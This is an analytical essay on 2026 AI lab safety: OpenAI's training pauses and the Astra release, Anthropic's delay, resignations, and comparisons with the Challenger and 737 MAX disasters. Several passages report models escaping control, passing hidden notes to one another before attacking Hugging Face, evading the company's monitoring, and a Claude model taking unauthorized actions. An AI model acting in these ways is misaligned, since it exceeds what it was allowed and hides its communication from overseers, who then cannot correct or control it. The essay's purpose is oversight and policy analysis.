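OpenAI confirmed on 18 August 2026 that it had slowed its training. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research.

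It also changed the burden of proof for stopping work. When the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This is much closer to the rule on American aircraft carriers than to the conference before the Challenger launch, because doubt now leads to a halt. It is not yet clear whether staff will use the rule when a halt is expensive.

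OpenAI's handling of Astra, its next major model, is less reassuring. The company wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra two days later.

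The framework had called for OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but continued those that met its new security requirements. That may have satisfied the rule, but OpenAI didn't write the Critical standard until it had a model that needed one, and it then had less than four weeks between its first warning and the release. People who set a standard under those conditions have a strong reason to choose one they can meet.

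Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The recurrence shows that the first repairs were incomplete, though OpenAI did at least pause again.

Anthropic followed a similar course. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). Then, on 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay covers pre-training, the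 first large stage of building a model, and lasts until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Liu also describes sceptics who wondered whether safety might become a standard excuse for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or because training is going badly. Evaluators working inside the company could, and Amodei's essay proposed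 a law giving them "employee-like access". This was only a proposal, though some news coverage could give the impression that Anthropic already had such evaluators.

The leading companies have all proposed more independent oversight, but it is uncertain how independent the evaluators would be. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes distrust of existing evaluators because some have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders.

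### What employees say

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes his charge that the two were racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for ensuring the safety of AI far more capable than people.

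Other researchers have left AI companies since 2024 and publicly explained why. According to Barkett and colleagues, several of them said that standards eroded as successive releases caused no visible harm.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and contented employees seldom announce their views. Hubinger's statement is more informative than most because it came from a senior employee who stayed and had something to lose by agreeing with a critic. But it is evidence of how dangerous Hubinger thinks the technology is, not of whether Anthropic shortened a test or ignored a result.

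Amodei is more hopeful. According to Ortutay, he wrote in November that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This assurance is weaker than the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February, because it doesn't specify a threshold for stopping.

By 1985 most people working on the shuttle's seals had come to accept the damage. But at least some people close to the danger at the AI companies, including senior ones, are openly alarmed, as Coxon and Hubinger are.

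### Which pressures are at work?

The companies' own policies mention competition. OpenAI's framework has the clause about less careful rivals, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But OpenAI's leaders have asked governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone, as one would expect of a company that fears the consequences of stopping alone.

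American officials also point to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Curi and colleagues report. This is a reason for the United States to move quickly, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have to race each other, which is what Coxon complained about.

Developers are also under financial pressure. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu reports that some shareholders were disappointed that the company was not catching up with Anthropic. Mills wrote in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which put them under pressure to keep improving their models. Goldman Sachs expects spending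 on AI's expansion to exceed $7 trillion over five years, and Mills argues that developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that spending.

However, the timing of OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay suggests that financial pressure doesn't always override caution. The reports of shareholders' disappointment came out within a day of OpenAI's announcement that it had paused training. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after selling shares to the public for the first time. Both companies may have put safety first, but the dates also fit commercial motives. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion, so it could afford a delay more easily than a few weeks earlier, and an escaped model that caused real damage would have harmed either company far more than a six-week delay.

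Social pressure has pushed AI companies both towards and away from caution. Public alarm grew after the July break-ins, and the companies tightened their security soon afterwards, which supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's view that social pressure often helps to correct failures after the event. Inside the companies, belief in the mission may have a more mixed effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and still gives talks to employees of AI companies, told Mills that these employees constantly ask themselves whether to stop and whether they are "the good guys". Those who decide that their company is good, and that worse people would otherwise build the technology, have a moral reason to work faster as well as a financial one, and the moral reason is harder to remove with a fine.

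### Are AI companies repeating the pattern of earlier disasters?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are cutting safety margins under pressure. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from the people in charge, and overseers who lose their independence. They find all four in AI development and consider the combination especially dangerous because the mechanisms "appeared singly" in the earlier cases.

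The Challenger disaster also involved several mechanisms at once. Before the launch, NASA had a crowded schedule, a record of safe flights, managers who did not pass on the engineers' objections, and safety staff who depended on the agency for money. If other earlier disasters also combined several mechanisms, finding several at AI companies doesn't show that those companies are unusually dangerous.

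The evidence for the four mechanisms also varies in quality. There is good evidence that independent oversight is weak, since the companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. Pressure to produce is clear from the companies' finances. The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Barkett and colleagues argue that each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. This is plausible, but OpenAI tightened its standards in August in response to a failure in testing, even though its releases had been mostly uneventful.

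The July break-ins don't fit Vaughan's theory very well either. Gioino reports that OpenAI's models had been passing notes to one another for months before they attacked Hugging Face. If staff had read the notes, judged them harmless and carried on, that would have been normalisation of deviance. But the company's monitoring failed to flag the attack, and Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) says the hack caught OpenAI officials unaware. That is closer to Rasmussen's picture of people working near a limit they can't see. The second escape, in September, is a better candidate for Vaughan's theory, because by then OpenAI knew what its models could do. To determine whether the theory applies, investigators would need to know which warnings staff saw between July and September and what they decided about them.

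Barkett and colleagues acknowledge such limits. They chose three disasters because the records were unusually complete, so their cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster. They also have little information from inside the AI companies. Resignations and revised policies could mean that companies are becoming used to danger, or that they are learning under difficult conditions. The people involved know far more about this kind of failure than NASA's managers did, but that knowledge doesn't remove the pressure on them to accept danger.

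They do propose a useful test. If companies are learning, changes to their policies should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, the changes should follow competitive events and become steadily more permissive. Three of the changes described above can serve as a first trial:

| Change | Direction | Main reasons or events behind it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Looser about rivals, stricter about misbehaving models | More developers, faster releases, a year's experience |
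| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Looser about pausing, stricter about reporting | Ambiguous tests, political climate, cost of acting alone |
| OpenAI's security rules, August 2026 | Stricter | Hugging Face break-in, Astra's test results |

The last change looks like learning. The other two are mixed, and their looser parts mostly concern competition. Three changes are too few to tell learning from drift. Suppose that 70 per cent of changes follow safety information at a company that is learning, and 30 per cent at one that is drifting. Finding that two changes out of three followed safety information would be only 2.3 times as likely at the learning company as at the drifting one, while finding 14 out of 20 would be nearly 900 times as likely.

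Researchers may soon have that many. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them since February. But the test has a weakness that Barkett and colleagues do not discuss. If a rival releases an important model almost every month, every policy change will come soon after a competitive event, even if competition didn't cause the change. Researchers would do better to compare what each revision permits with what the company's tests had found shortly before it, and to have people who don't know the dates classify the changes.

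### Should a careful company try to stay ahead?

Anthropic's leaders defend taking part in a race they consider dangerous. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. On this view, if somebody will build it anyway, the world is safer with a careful company at the front, because that company can show that safeguards are affordable, its researchers can study the most capable models, and governments will listen to it.

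Some evidence suggests that rivals copy good practice. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. OpenAI partly confirms this in a footnote to its 2025 framework, where it says that two of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such policies. A company without leading models would probably have had much less influence.

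But companies can copy weaker commitments as well as stronger ones. If Anthropic's promise to pause made it easier for safety staff at other companies to ask for a similar one, withdrawing it made that harder. Anthropic also concedes that its thresholds did not create the agreement about risk it had hoped for, and that the American government has moved slowly. It has therefore been easier to influence what companies publish than what they build.

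A careful company that leads the market also puts pressure on its competitors. OpenAI's shareholders wanted it to grow faster because Anthropic was outgrowing it. The more successful Anthropic is, the harder it becomes for OpenAI to slow down, even if Anthropic is the safer of the two.

Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to the race. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that researchers who help to make the models more powerful "are doing something wrong". If enough of them left, development would slow and the companies would find it harder to present themselves as responsible. But the companies would also lose the people most likely to object. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter cut conformity by about three quarters, so the departure of a few safety-minded colleagues could silence others who share their doubts.

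Whether safety staff should stay at an AI company depends largely on whether their objections change anything. An engineer who can stop a training run, or whose evidence has led managers to delay one, may do more good by staying, but one whose warnings nobody acts on is mostly improving the company's reputation. Outsiders can't tell from public documents which description fits most safety staff. Staff may also find it hard to judge, because a company can accept all their minor suggestions while refusing a major one.

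The case for staying ahead also depends on what the leader does with its lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is ahead can be more careful without losing, but only by giving up some of its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. If the company makes such delays routine and they lengthen as models become more dangerous, its argument for staying ahead will look much stronger. If it resumes on schedule each time regardless of what it finds, it will have used its lead to move faster rather than to be more careful.

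Joint limits would make safety depend less on each company's character. If both companies delay by six weeks, neither loses ground to the other. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for blocking the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These rules would restore something like the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, but would apply it to every company. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's statement at the time that it could not keep such a promise alone.

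According to Curi and colleagues, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores has warned that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Readers could check whether the companies mean what they say about limits by comparing the essays with the amendments their lobbyists ask for. Bessent's objection is harder to answer, because an American law would not bind developers in China. Such a law could still slow the race between American companies, but how long they could safely slow down would depend on how far behind the Chinese developers were, and on whether China's government could be persuaded to accept limits that each side could check.
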